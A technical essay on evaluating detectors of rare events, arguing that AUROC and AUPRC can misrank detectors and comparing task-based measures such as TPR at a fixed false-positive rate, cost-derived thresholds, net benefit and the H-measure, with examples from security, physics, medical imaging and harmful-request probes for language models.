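AUROC cannot reverse a ranking if both detectors produce normal scores in which events and harmless cases have the same variance. A single number then describes each detector completely. This is the detectability index d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two means divided by their common standard deviation. It gives

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

TPR at FPR u = Φ(d′ − z_u),

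where z_u is the point that a share u of a standard normal distribution exceeds, such as 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%. Both expressions rise with d′. The detector with the higher AUROC therefore has the higher d′, and so the higher TPR at every FPR between 0 and 100%. The curves are nested inside each other and never cross.

The raw scores don't need to be normal. A ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough if some increasing transformation would make both distributions normal with equal variance. The transformation can differ between the two detectors.

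Without equal variance, d′ changes with the threshold. One can estimate it at any operating point as the difference between the normal deviates of the true and false positive rates. For detector A, d′ is 2 at every threshold. For detector B, it is 2.9 at an FPR of 0.1%, 2.0 at 10% and 1.4 at 50%. Someone who knew only B's AUROC and assumed equal variance would calculate a d′ of 1.77 and expect B to catch 9% of events at an FPR of 0.1%, when it actually catches 44%.

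Swets (1986) makes this point more generally in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*. Each index of accuracy implies a ROC curve of a certain form, and that form identifies a model of how the detector tells the two kinds of case apart. Anyone who reports only d′ therefore makes a claim about the shape of the curve as well as the quality of the detector.

To test the claim, one can plot both rates as normal deivates. The ROC curve is then a straight line for any detector whose harmless and event scores are both normally distributed. Its slope is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the event scores, which is 1 for A and ½ for B. Lines with different slopes cross exactly once, so a reversal is impossible only when the lines are parallel, although the crossing may be at an FPR too low to matter in practice.

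Real detectors have a variety of slopes. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) found that straight lines with varying slopes fitted the curves from psychological experiments and several practical fields of diagnosis well. In *The effects of criterion variability on relative operating characteristics*, Brown and Emmerich (1995) report that people listening for faint sounds often produce slopes below 1, meaning their event scores are more spread out, as B's are. *Binormal model*, a chapter of an online textbook on ROC analysis, mentions a clinical dataset that, judged by eye, a model with unequal variances fitted better. These results give little support for assuming equal variance without checking, though they don't show how often the curves of two language-model monitors cross.

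### Mixed events and hard negatives

Equal variance is especially unlikely in rare-event detection. Events often vary in difficulty, which spreads out their scores, and harmless cases often include a few hard negatives, which add a long upper tail to scores that would otherwise be low.

AUROC can reverse a ranking when some events are harder to detect than others. Suppose detector C recognises explicit requests for help with a crime much more easily than disguised ones. Half of the events are explicit, with a mean score of 4, and half are disguised, with a mean score of 1. Harmless cases have a mean score of 0, and all three groups have a standard deviation of 1. C's AUROC is 0.879, the average of 0.998 for explicit requests and 0.760 for disguised ones. At an FPR of 0.1%, C catches 82% of the explicit requests and 2% of the disguised ones, or 42% overall. Detector A has a higher AUROC but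 catches only 14% of events at that FPR.

Suppose a detector D gives events scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of all harmless cases followed the standard normal distribution, D would have an AUROC of 0.983 and catch 46% of events at an FPR of 0.1%. Now suppose 1% of the harmless cases are hard negatives that D cannot distinguish from events, such as novelists' questions about poisons. AUROC hardly changes, because each event still outscores almost all of the other 99%. But a million cases now include about 10,000 hard negatives, and an FPR of 0.1% allows only 1,000 false alerts. The threshold must rise until D flags only about a tenth of the hard negatives, and therefore only about a tenth of the events.

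| Detector | AUROC | TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.921 | 14% |
| B | 0.895 | 44% |
| C, with explicit and disguised events | 0.879 | 42% |
| D, without hard negatives | 0.983 | 46% |
| D, with 1% hard negatives | 0.978 | 10% |

If A gives the hard negatives the same low scores as other harmless cases, its results don't change. It then catches more events than D within the budget, even though D's AUROC is higher by almost 0.06. Hard negatives can thus lower a detector's ROC curve mostly in a region that contributes little to AUROC. If the test set contained no hard negatives, neither measure would reveal the problem, since D would appear to catch 46% of events.

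C finds three times as many events as A at the same budget, but nearly all of them are explicit requests. If A's scores are equally good for both kinds, it catches 14% of the disguised requests, seven times C's share. An operator who mainly fears careful criminals might therefore prefer A. AUROC also ranks A higher, but it would do so even if the disguised requests were trivial, because it counts every event equally. The overall TPR also counts every event equally, so an operator who considers some events more important than others has to give those events more weight in the task measure.

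### Attacks in a provenance log

An example from computer security needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (Berrada, Cheney and colleagues, 2019) describes detectors that look for long-running, stealthy intrusions in provenance logs, which record what each process on a computer does and how the processes are connected. The detectors ranked processes by how unusual they were, for an analyst to check in order. In the largest dataset, only 46 of more than 282,000 processes belonged to the attack. Even at ten seconds per process, an analyst would need over 23 days to check 200,000 of them.

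Berrada and colleagues describe two possible rankings of 200,000 processes. In one, all the attack processes rank between 900 and 1,000. Each outranks at least 99.5% of the harmless processes, so AUROC is above 0.995, but they consider this result "nearly useless". In the other, half of the attack processes are in the top ten and half are near rank 100,000. The first half outranks almost all the harmless processes and the second half outranks about 50% of them, so AUROC is about 0.75. They think this ranking might be very valuable, because the analyst would notice the attack almost at once.

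The choice between the two depends on how far down the list the analyst gets. Suppose there are 20 attack processes.

| Processes the analyst checks | Attack processes found, AUROC above 0.995 | Attack processes found, AUROC about 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 899 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 |

Checking 1,000 processes would take less than three hours at ten seconds each, a figure Berrada and colleagues call optimistic. "Nearly useless" is therefore too harsh for a team that can spend a morning on each log. It is fair for an analyst who can check only a few hundred processes, or who stops trusting the detector after hundreds of false alarms in a row. If one attack process is enough to reveal the rest, finding the ten at the top may be almost as useful as finding all 20, and the analyst could check those ten within two minutes.

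Berrada and colleagues prefer a score from research on search engines, the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each attack process at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is divided by the total for a perfect ranking to give a score of at most 1. With 20 attack processes, nDCG is about 0.29 for the ranking with the higher AUROC and 0.73 for the other, reversing the order given by AUROC. However, nDCG is still an aggregate score, and it would be higher for the ranking with ten early hits even if a team always checks 1,000 processes.

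In earlier experiments on the same data, two of the researchers found AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.99, while nDCG mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The two scores were only loosely correlated, so the choice between them could affect which detector looked best. High AUROCs alone could make every detector look better than it was without changing the ranking.

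## Measures defined by the task: false-alarm budgets, costs and detectability

An operator who knows how many false alarms are acceptable, or how much harm a missed event would do, can compare detectors on that basis. The resulting measures don't all favour the detector that does best at low false-positive rates. If a missed event does enough harm, the best threshold can flag a tenth of all harmless cases, even when events are extremely rare.

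### Limits on false alarms and misses

The simplest task measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* obtains it by tightening the threshold until the FPR is within the limit, then recording the share of events that the detector still flags. This measure suits a service in which each false alarm inconveniences someone and the operator knows roughly how much traffic to expect. One of the paper's examples is a safety classifier that disrupts millions of users by wrongly flagging 10% of harmless queries. When events are rare, almost all cases are harmless, so limiting the FPR also limits the number of false alerts.

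Precision at a fixed recall suits an operator who must find a certain share of the events and wants to know how much work this will take. RARE25, the competition on early tumours, used a recall of 90%. Once the recall and the prevalence are fixed, the detector with the lower FPR has the higher precision. Which detector is better can depend on the required recall. Suppose 100 events occur in a million cases. To find 90 of them, detector A from the previous section, which has the higher AUROC, raises about 236,000 false alerts and detector B about 406,000. To find only 40, A raises about 12,100 false alerts and B about 470.

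Partial AUROC is the area under one stretch of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of zero up to some limit α. With R(u) for the TPR at an FPR of u, dividing the area by α gives an average TPR:

(1/α) ∫₀^α R(u) du.

The partial AUC up to a false-positive rate (FPR) of α suits an operator whose false-alarm budget varies from week to week but never exceeds α. It weights all FPRs up to α equally, so with a limit of 1%, nine tenths of the weight is on FPRs between 0.1% and 1%.

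A logarithmic FPR axis spreads the weight differently. Between the limits a and b, the average TPR on such an axis is

[1 / ln(b/a)] ∫ₐᵇ R(u)/u du,

which gives every tenfold range of FPRs the same weight. The lower limit must be above zero because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, compute this area for FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. They study probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and use them to detect requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. They argue that ordinary AUROC can hide what happens at low FPRs, while the TPR at a single FPR is often too sensitive to noise.

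On biological conversations, a probe built by He and colleagues had an AUROC of 98.21%, compared with 97.40% for an earlier design. They report that the change of design also improved the logarithmic area by 16.80% and the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 35.55%. All three measures ranked the two probes in the same order, but someone who saw only the AUROCs might have considered them equally good.

The logarithmic measure is still an aggregate score. It gives half of its weight to FPRs between 1% and 10%, or 10,000 to 100,000 false alerts per million exchanges, and none to FPRs below 0.1%. The measure can therefore misrank two detectors for an operator who can handle only 100 false alerts per million.

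| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.895 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 14% | 44% |
| Average TPR for FPRs from 0 to 1% | 26% | 53% |
| Average TPR for FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, logarithmic axis | 40% | 60% |
| FPR at a TPR of 90% (lower is better) | 23.6% | 40.6% |

### The cost of a miss and the slope of the ROC curve

Each of these measures requires somebody to choose a limit. Costs offer a way to derive one. Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, gives the standard formula for the expected cost of a classifier. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, the expected cost per case is

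π · m · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · f · FPR.

Now suppose the operator loosens the threshold slightly, so that the FPR rises by dFPR and the TPR by dTPR. The extra false alarms cost (1 − π) · f · dFPR, and the extra detections save π · m · dTPR. Loosening the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger. On a concave ROC curve, the slope dTPR/dFPR falls as the FPR rises, so the best threshold is the one at which the two amounts are equal:

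slope = [(1 − π) · f] / [π · m].

If the prevalence is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the slope is 9,999/100, or about 100, and the best FPR is near 0.05% for both detectors. If a miss is instead as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the slope is about 1, and the best FPR is 8.4% for detector B and 15.9% for detector A. The table gives the results for a million cases with 100 events, with costs measured in false alarms.

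| A miss is as bad as | Detector | Best FPR | Events found | False alerts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | A | 0.048% | 10 | 480 | 9,500 |
| 100 false alarms | B | 0.055% | 41 | 550 | 6,500 |
| 10,000 false alarms | A | 15.9% | 84 | 158,700 | 317,000 |
| 10,000 false alarms | B | 8.4% | 76 | 84,400 | 323,000 |

In the first case, detector B saves 35% of the cost of having no detector, whereas detector A saves 5%. In the second case, A is better by less than 2%. The ranking reverses when a miss is as bad as about 9,300 false alarms.

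Events were equally rare in both cases, so rarity alone does not make the low-FPR region the one that matters. The prevalence and the cost of a miss appear in the formula only as a product, so the slope hardly changes if an event becomes ten times rarer but ten times as harmful. Arguing for a strict FPR limit because events are rare therefore assumes that a miss is not harmful enough to offset the rarity. This is a fair assumption for card fraud, where the loss is limited to the amount stolen, but it is less obvious for a probe meant to detect people trying to make biological weapons.

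The formula also assumes that every false alarm costs the same. This may be roughly true if each alert triggers a quick automatic check. But three reviewers who can read 1,500 alerts cannot act on 158,700, however bad a miss would be, and they may start to ignore alerts long before the number gets that high. In such a deployment, the false-alarm budget determines the operating point, and the TPR at that budget is the better measure.

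### Net benefit

Few operators can say exactly how many false alarms a miss is worth. Decision-curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, lets them compare detectors over a range of answers. It starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest probability of an event at which the user would still want to act. A doctor who would order a biopsy for a patient with a 5% chance of cancer, but not for one with a smaller chance, has a p of 5%. This doctor accepts 19 needless biopsies for each cancer found. In general, p/(1 − p) equals f/m, and the net benefit of a detector is

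net benefit = π · TPR − (1 − π) · FPR · p/(1 − p).

The first term is the share of all cases that are hits. The second is the share that are false alarms, multiplied by the number of hits the user considers equal in value to avoiding one false alarm. Net benefit equals π minus the expected cost divided by m, so at any given p it ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost.

The unit of net benefit is easier to interpret, however. For a user who considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, detector B's net benefit per million cases is 35, which is as good as finding 35 events with no false alarms. Detector A's is 5. For a user who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the figures are 68.3 for A and 67.7 for B. The threshold probability is then almost equal to the prevalence, and when the two are equal, net benefit is π times the Peirce skill score.

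A decision curve plots net benefit against p. It usually includes two reference lines, one for flagging everything and one for flagging nothing, which always has a net benefit of zero. If one detector has the higher curve for every p that a reasonable user might choose, users can choose that detector without settling the exact costs. If the curves cross within that range, the choice depends on a disagreement about harm that more testing can't resolve.

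Decision-curve analysis normally treats the detector's score as a probability and flags a case when the score reaches p. A detector that ranks cases well but gives exaggerated probabilities therefore operates at the wrong threshold and loses net benefit. The figures for A and B assume that each operator has found the best threshold, which requires enough labelled cases.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

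AUROC implicitly assumes a distribution over the relative costs of misses and false alarms. Hand (2009) derived this distribution and objected that it changes from one detector to the next.

Suppose users disagree about costs. Let c be the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs together, m/(m + f), and suppose each user sets the threshold that is best for their own c. To average their losses, one needs a distribution of c. AUROC corresponds to a distribution that one can generate by drawing a random case from the traffic, using its score t as the threshold, and finding the user for whom this threshold is best. If e(t) and h(t) are the densities of event scores and harmless scores, that user has

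c = (1 − π)h(t) / [π · e(t) + (1 − π)h(t)].

The denominator is also the density from which t comes, so it cancels in the average. With m + f set to 1, the average loss is

π(1 − π) ∫ [(1 − TPR)h(t) + FPR · e(t)] dt = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

The last step works because each of the two terms in the integral is the chance that a random event scores below a random harmless case. A higher AUROC therefore means a lower average loss, but the average is taken over a distribution of c that depends on e and h, which are properties of the detector. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, AUROC averages detector A's loss over a population in which half of the users consider a miss worse than 74,000 false alarms. For detector B, the figure is 53,000. How bad a miss is depends on the problem, so it should not change when someone tests a different detector.

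Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of c for every detector. In the version Berrar gives, the density is proportional to c(1 − c), which is highest where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The H-measure is 1 minus the ratio of the detector's average loss to the average loss from flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is better at each c. It is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

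At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this H-measure is about 0.18 for detector B and below 0.01 for detector A, the reverse of their order by AUROC. That reversal is a poor reason to trust the H-measure for rare events, because more than 99.9% of its weight goes to users who consider a miss less bad than 100 false alarms. Detector A's strength at higher FPRs therefore counts for almost nothing, and a user who considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms would choose the wrong detector by following this measure. The H-measure applies the same distribution of costs to every detector, but someone still has to choose a distribution that fits the task.

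*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) makes a similar complaint, calling Hand's assumptions arbitrary. It also reports that defenders of ROC analysis find his cost distribution unnatural and have shown AUROC to be consistent under slightly different assumptions. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) says the charge of incoherence applies only when the decision about an object depends solely on its own score and the threshold. The charge doesn't apply to an operator who always flags a set share of the traffic, because whether a case is flagged then also depends on the other cases' scores.

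AUROC does have a consistent meaning for such operators. If the share they flag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, their average TPR is

π/2 + (1 − π) · AUROC,

which rises with AUROC in the same way for every detector. This answers the charge of incoherence but not the objection about rare events. An operator who is as likely to flag 80% of all traffic as 0.1% of it is no more realistic than one who considers all FPRs equally likely.

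Berrar defends AUROC for its robustness to noise. He added several types and amounts of noise to synthetic and real data and found that AUROC was, overall, the most robust of the established measures he compared, including the H-measure. The differences were not dramatic at low noise levels. Robustness is useful when labels are unreliable, but even a very stable score can rank the wrong detector first for a given false-alarm budget.

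The two sides are closer than the word "incoherent" suggests. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) cites earlier research showing that common measures, including AUROC, are expected misclassification costs under particular assumptions. Apart from two small variations, the H-measure is a rescaled version of the area under the cost curve, which Berrar credits to Drummond and Holte. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) notes that the usual calculation of the H-measure assumes a ROC curve without dents, and that filling in the dents overstates the classifier's performance unless its owner modifies it to match.

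### Signal and background in particle physics

Physicists who search for a new particle want to know whether it exists, and they don't need to identify every collision that produced one. Elwood and Krücker (2018), in *Direct optimisation of the discovery significance when training neural networks*, explain that a search can therefore succeed even if it discards many signal events, provided that the events it keeps are sufficiently pure. They argue that neither accuracy nor the ROC curve is the right thing to optimise.

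The standard measure follows from counting. If a search expects B background events, the actual number typically varies by about √B. An excess of S signal events is then S/√B standard deviations, and physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. A classifier keeps a share TPR of the signal and a share FPR of the background, so it multiplies the significance by

TPR / √FPR.

Aarrestad and colleagues call this the significance improvement. Where it peaks, loosening the threshold enough to admit 2% more background also admits 1% more signal. At an FPR of 0.1%, it is about 14 for detector B and 4.4 for detector A. At an FPR of 10%, it is about 2.4 for both.

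The Dark Machines challenge tested whether AUROC identified the best methods for this purpose. Aarrestad and colleagues compared more than 1,000 versions of anomaly detectors on 34 combinations of a hypothetical signal and a selection of collisions. The methods with the best AUROC were often not the best at a fixed low FPR. The methods with the highest worst-case TPR across signals at an FPR of 1% had unimpressive AUROCs, and at an FPR of 0.01% every method missed at least one signal completely. Some methods did well at very strict thresholds but poorly at moderate ones, so even low-FPR comparisons need a specified FPR.

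Uncertainty about the background can also change how detectors rank. Elwood and Krücker simulated a search for a heavy partner of the top quark. They trained one network with cross entropy, a standard loss function, and another to maximise an estimate of the discovery significance. The table shows their results for a version of the search in which the signal closely resembles the background.

| Uncertainty in the background | Training | Signal events kept | Background events kept | Significance |
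|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cross entropy | 74.4 | 18.2 | 10.7 ± 0.3 |
| 10% | Significance | 78.4 | 19.4 | 10.8 ± 0.3 |
| 50% | Cross entropy | 40.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 ± 0.3 |
| 50% | Significance | 11.9 | 0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.6 |

With a well-known background, the two networks were about equally good. With a poorly known one, the better network kept less than a third as many signal events as the other, because it removed nearly all of the background. Ranking the networks by how many signal events they found would have put the other one first.

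The maximum significance improvement is risky to report. For detector B it keeps growing as the threshold becomes stricter, and in real data the strictest thresholds leave few background events to count. *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average maximum of about 41 when the threshold could leave as few as one background event, and 17 for the same classifiers when it had to leave at least 100.

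### Lesions and whole-image error

Researchers in medical imaging met the same problem when they compared methods for producing images. A common score, the root mean squared error (RMSE), measures how far an image's pixels are from those of a reference image. It averages over the whole image, but a lesion may cover very little of it. Suppose a scan has 256 × 256 pixels and a lesion covers 25 of them, each 20 grey levels brighter than the surrounding tissue. Erasing the lesion adds 0.15 to the mean squared error, while an error of one grey level in every pixel, which no radiologist would notice, adds 1.

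*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) compares two images from a brain scan to which a simulated lesion had been added. The lesion disappeared from the image produced by a neural network with an eighth of the usual data, while it was still visible in the one produced by a conventional method with a quarter of the data. Yet the image without the lesion had the lower (better) RMSE. It also looked good enough for diagnosis, so a radiologist would have had little reason to distrust it.

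In a study by Jensen and colleagues, three readers looked for liver metastases in CT scans. The readers gave higher quality scores to images that a neural network had reconstructed from reduced-dose scans, but they found fewer lesions in them.

| | Standard dose, conventional method | Reduced dose, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in metastases | 3.5 | 4.2 |
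| Lesions found (of 161) | 159 | 136 |

Because the dose and the method changed together, the study can't show which caused the loss, but the reversal holds either way. A hospital that relied on either quality measure would have chosen the images in which readers missed 25 lesions over those in which they missed 2.

*Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (Jha, Myers and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar result for heart scans. A neural network that removed noise from low-dose images improved their scores for fidelity to a reference image, but it did not make defects in blood flow easier to detect and may have made them harder to detect. The paper recommends that an evaluation specify the clinical task, the patients, the imaging process, the method for extracting the relevant information from the image, and the measure of success.

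The third item matters because the value of an image depends on its reader. *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of an image, from numerical observers with limited abilities, some of which imitate human readers. Processing an image, for example by removing noise, cannot help the ideal observer because it adds no information about the patient. It can still help a limited observer, such as a radiologist, by making the existing information easier to use.

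Imaging researchers often use AUROC to summarise how well an observer detects lesions. AUROC is closer to this task than RMSE, which can mislead. But if the images are for a screening programme with a strict limit on false alarms, selecting an imaging system by AUROC can still lead to the wrong choice, for the same reasons that AUROC can misrank detectors.

### Membership inference and the use of strict limits in security

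Security researchers had long known that intrusion detectors need very low FPRs, as Axelsson's calculation shows. In privacy research, reporting the TPR at a very low FPR spread after Carlini and colleagues published *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* in 2022. A membership inference attack is a method for determining whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was part of a model's training data. According to *Reasoning's Razor*, Carlini and colleagues found that an attack can look strong on average accuracy yet fail to identify a single training record at a realistic threshold. They therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR, for example below 0.1%, and designed an attack called LiRA for these conditions.

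An invented example shows what averages can miss. Suppose 100,000 records were in the training data (members) and another 100,000 were not. Attack X identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses at random on all other records. Attack Y's scores are normally distributed with the same variance for members and non-members, but the mean is slightly higher for members.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
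|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Members identified with 100 false accusations | about 1,100 | about 315 |
| Members identified with 1 false accusation | about 1,000 | about 5 |

Attack X is barely better than guessing by AUROC, but it identifies about 1,000 people almost without error. Attack Y is right more often on average but can't identify anyone with much confidence. A company that used AUROC to decide which of the two leaks to fix first would choose the wrong one if it mainly cared about how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

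Members make up half of the records in this example, so they are not rare. The low FPR matters because an attacker gains little from an accusation that is probably wrong. According to *Reasoning's Razor*, later privacy research widely adopted the practice. Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike a model's training data, commonly fix the TPR instead, at 95%, and report the FPR.

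## Whether precision-recall area ranks rare-event detectors better

Many researchers switch to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, because of AUROC's weakness with rare events. AUPRC gives far more weight to the highest-scoring cases than AUROC does, so it often favours the detector that does better under a tight limit on false alarms. But AUPRC can also misrank two detectors, and its ranking can change with the share of events in the test set.

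### The precision-recall curve and its area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. At the loosest threshold the detector flags everything, so recall is 100% and precision equals the prevalence. A detector that scores cases at random has about that precision at every threshold, so the area under its curve (AUPRC) is also about equal to the prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this area as 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.09 with ten harmless cases to each event. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1.

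Researchers often compute the area as average precision. They rank the cases from highest to lowest score, calculate the precision at each event, and average these values. If the only two events rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this method because joining the points of the curve with straight lines overestimates the area.

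The overestimate can be large. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, consider a dataset with 433 events and 56,164 harmless cases, and a detector with one known operating point, at which it finds 2% of the events with no false alarms. A straight line from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50. The correct area is 0.031, because precision falls sharply once the detector has to find more than those first few events.

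At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, AUPRC is about 0.28 for detector B from the earlier sections and 0.01 for detector A, so B ranks higher by AUPRC and A ranks higher by AUROC. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of 11.5%, so B is better for an operator whose FPR limit is below that, and A is better for an operator with a higher limit.

### The argument for replacing AUROC

The usual case for AUPRC has three premises and a conclusion:

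1. When events are rare, harmless cases are so numerous that a large rise in false alarms barely changes the FPR.
2. AUROC depends only on the TPR and the FPR, so it can be very high for a detector whose alerts are mostly false.
3. Precision compares false alarms with hits, so it drops when false alarms outnumber hits.
4. Developers should therefore compare detectors of rare events by AUPRC.

Davis and Goadrich illustrate the premises with two algorithms for detecting cancer. On a ROC plot, both look close to perfect and about equally good. On a precision-recall plot, one is clearly better and both have a lot of room for improvement. Saito and Rehmsmeier use two sets of 20 cases, one with ten events and the other with five. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% has the same accuracy on both, but its precision drops from 60% to 33%. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mainly concerned that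 people misread ROC plots, and they assume the final test set has about the same share of events as the real population.

The premises are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a score that is too high for every detector can still rank them correctly. Davis and Goadrich prove that one detector's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its precision-recall curve does, since a lower FPR at the same recall means a higher precision. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only if their curves cross, and then the better detector depends on the task.

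Davis and Goadrich also give an example of such a disagreement, with 20 events and 2,000 harmless cases.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve I's detector ranks over half of the events near the top, so it is better for someone who can follow up only a few alerts. Curve II has the same AUROC and AUPRC as a detector that spreads all 20 events evenly through the 500 highest-scoring harmless cases, and so finds them all with no more than 500 false alarms. Curve I's detector would raise about 750 false alarms or more before finding all 20, because a concave curve with its AUROC can't reach a TPR of 100% any sooner. The example proves that the two scores can disagree, but the detector with the higher AUPRC is better only for some users.

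The stronger claim has nevertheless spread widely. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers for *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) and found 424 that called AUPRC the better score for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at precision-recall curves but never say that the area under them should replace AUROC.

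Researchers still claim that precision-recall area (AUPRC) ranks rare-event detectors better. *VAE-Inf* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with demonstrating that AUPRC is more informative when classes are highly imbalanced. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods very differently on imbalanced test sets. It recommends AUPRC as the first choice because it covers all thresholds. But AUROC also covers all thresholds, and the disagreement between the two scores doesn't show which one ranks the methods correctly.

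### How the two scores weight false alarms

McDermott and colleagues' first theorem puts both scores in the same form. Use each event's score t as a threshold in turn, and let the flag rate be the share of all cases that score above t. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)].

The first line restates how AUROC is calculated from pairs. In the second, (1 − π) × FPR(t) is the share of all cases that are false alarms. Dividing it by the flag rate gives the share of alerts that are false, which is 1 minus the precision.

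AUROC thus counts every false alarm equally, while AUPRC divides each one's weight by the flag rate. A false alarm gets a weight of 100,000 when the detector flags ten cases in a million, and a weight of 2 when it flags half of them. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the scores depends on which false alarms matter, not on class imbalance. This goes slightly too far, because the flag rate depends on prevalence. The flag rate also depends on the detector, so AUPRC applies different weights to different detectors, which is much the same objection that Hand raised against AUROC.

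Their second theorem compares how much AUROC and AUPRC rise when one ranking mistake is fixed. A mistake here is an event ranked immediately below a harmless case, and swapping the two fixes it. Each fix raises AUROC by the same amount, one divided by the number of pairs of an event and a harmless case. According to the theorem, AUPRC always rises more when the mistake is higher up the list.

The size of the difference is easy to calculate for average precision. If an event moves from rank k + 1 to rank k, and it is the jth event from the top of a list with n events, average precision rises by

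j / [n × k × (k + 1)].

With 100 events, moving the first event from second place to first adds 0.005 to the precision-recall area. Moving the fiftieth event from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000 adds 0.0000005, or one ten-thousandth as much.

The formula also shows that the theorem has exceptions. Suppose a list starts with four harmless cases, followed by five events, one harmless case and one last event. Swapping the fourth harmless case with the event just below it adds 0.0083 to average precision, but swapping the last harmless case with the last event adds more, 0.0091. Such exceptions require a dense run of events below the top of the list, which is unlikely when events are rare, so the general pattern holds for most rare-event detectors.

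McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when misses are very harmful, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody knows how people will use the detector, since there is no reason to prioritize correcting one error over another.

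The advice about unknown uses is the least convincing for rare events. Developers may not know the exact false-alarm budget, but they usually know that nobody will review 500,000 out of a million exchanges. Fixing a ranking mistake in the middle of the list would help no one, but it would raise AUROC as much as fixing the same mistake at the top.

### Groups with different prevalence

AUPRC can also favour one group over another. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem applies to two groups and a detector that is calibrated for the group with fewer events, so that, for example, 30% of that group's cases with a score of 0.3 are events. As events in that group become ever rarer, the fix that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be between two members of the other group. Calibrated scores are low in a group with few events, so its cases are far down the list, where improvements raise AUPRC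 only slightly.

A simulation tested this with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were events. One procedure repeatedly fixed whichever mistake raised the chosen score most. Another shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version with the best score, so some cases could be ranked better while others were ranked worse. When the procedures maximised AUROC, detection improved in both groups. When they maximised AUPRC, the 5% group benefited much more, and under random shuffling the 1% group's AUROC fell. Each group had only 100 or 200 cases, so the 1% group had about one or two events. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect would be in practice.

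The results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets and split each by sex and by race, which gave eight comparisons. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with more events when prevalences differed more. The correlation between the prevalence gap and this effect was 0.905, but it was calculated from only eight points, and all the gaps were smaller than in the simulation.

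A company could face the same problem with a detector that covers two products. If harmful requests are 50 times as common in one product as in the other, selecting versions by AUPRC may mostly improve detection in the first product, even if harm in the second would be worse.

### Two detectors that AUPRC misranks

Two new detectors, C and D, unrelated to the earlier C and D, score a million cases that include 100 events. Detector C scores 20 events above every harmless case, while Detector D spreads 90 events evenly through the top 0.1% of harmless cases. Both rank everything else at random.

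| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Events found with 20 alerts | 20 | 2 |
| Events found with 240 alerts | 20 | 20 |
| Events found at an FPR of 0.1% | 20 | 90 |

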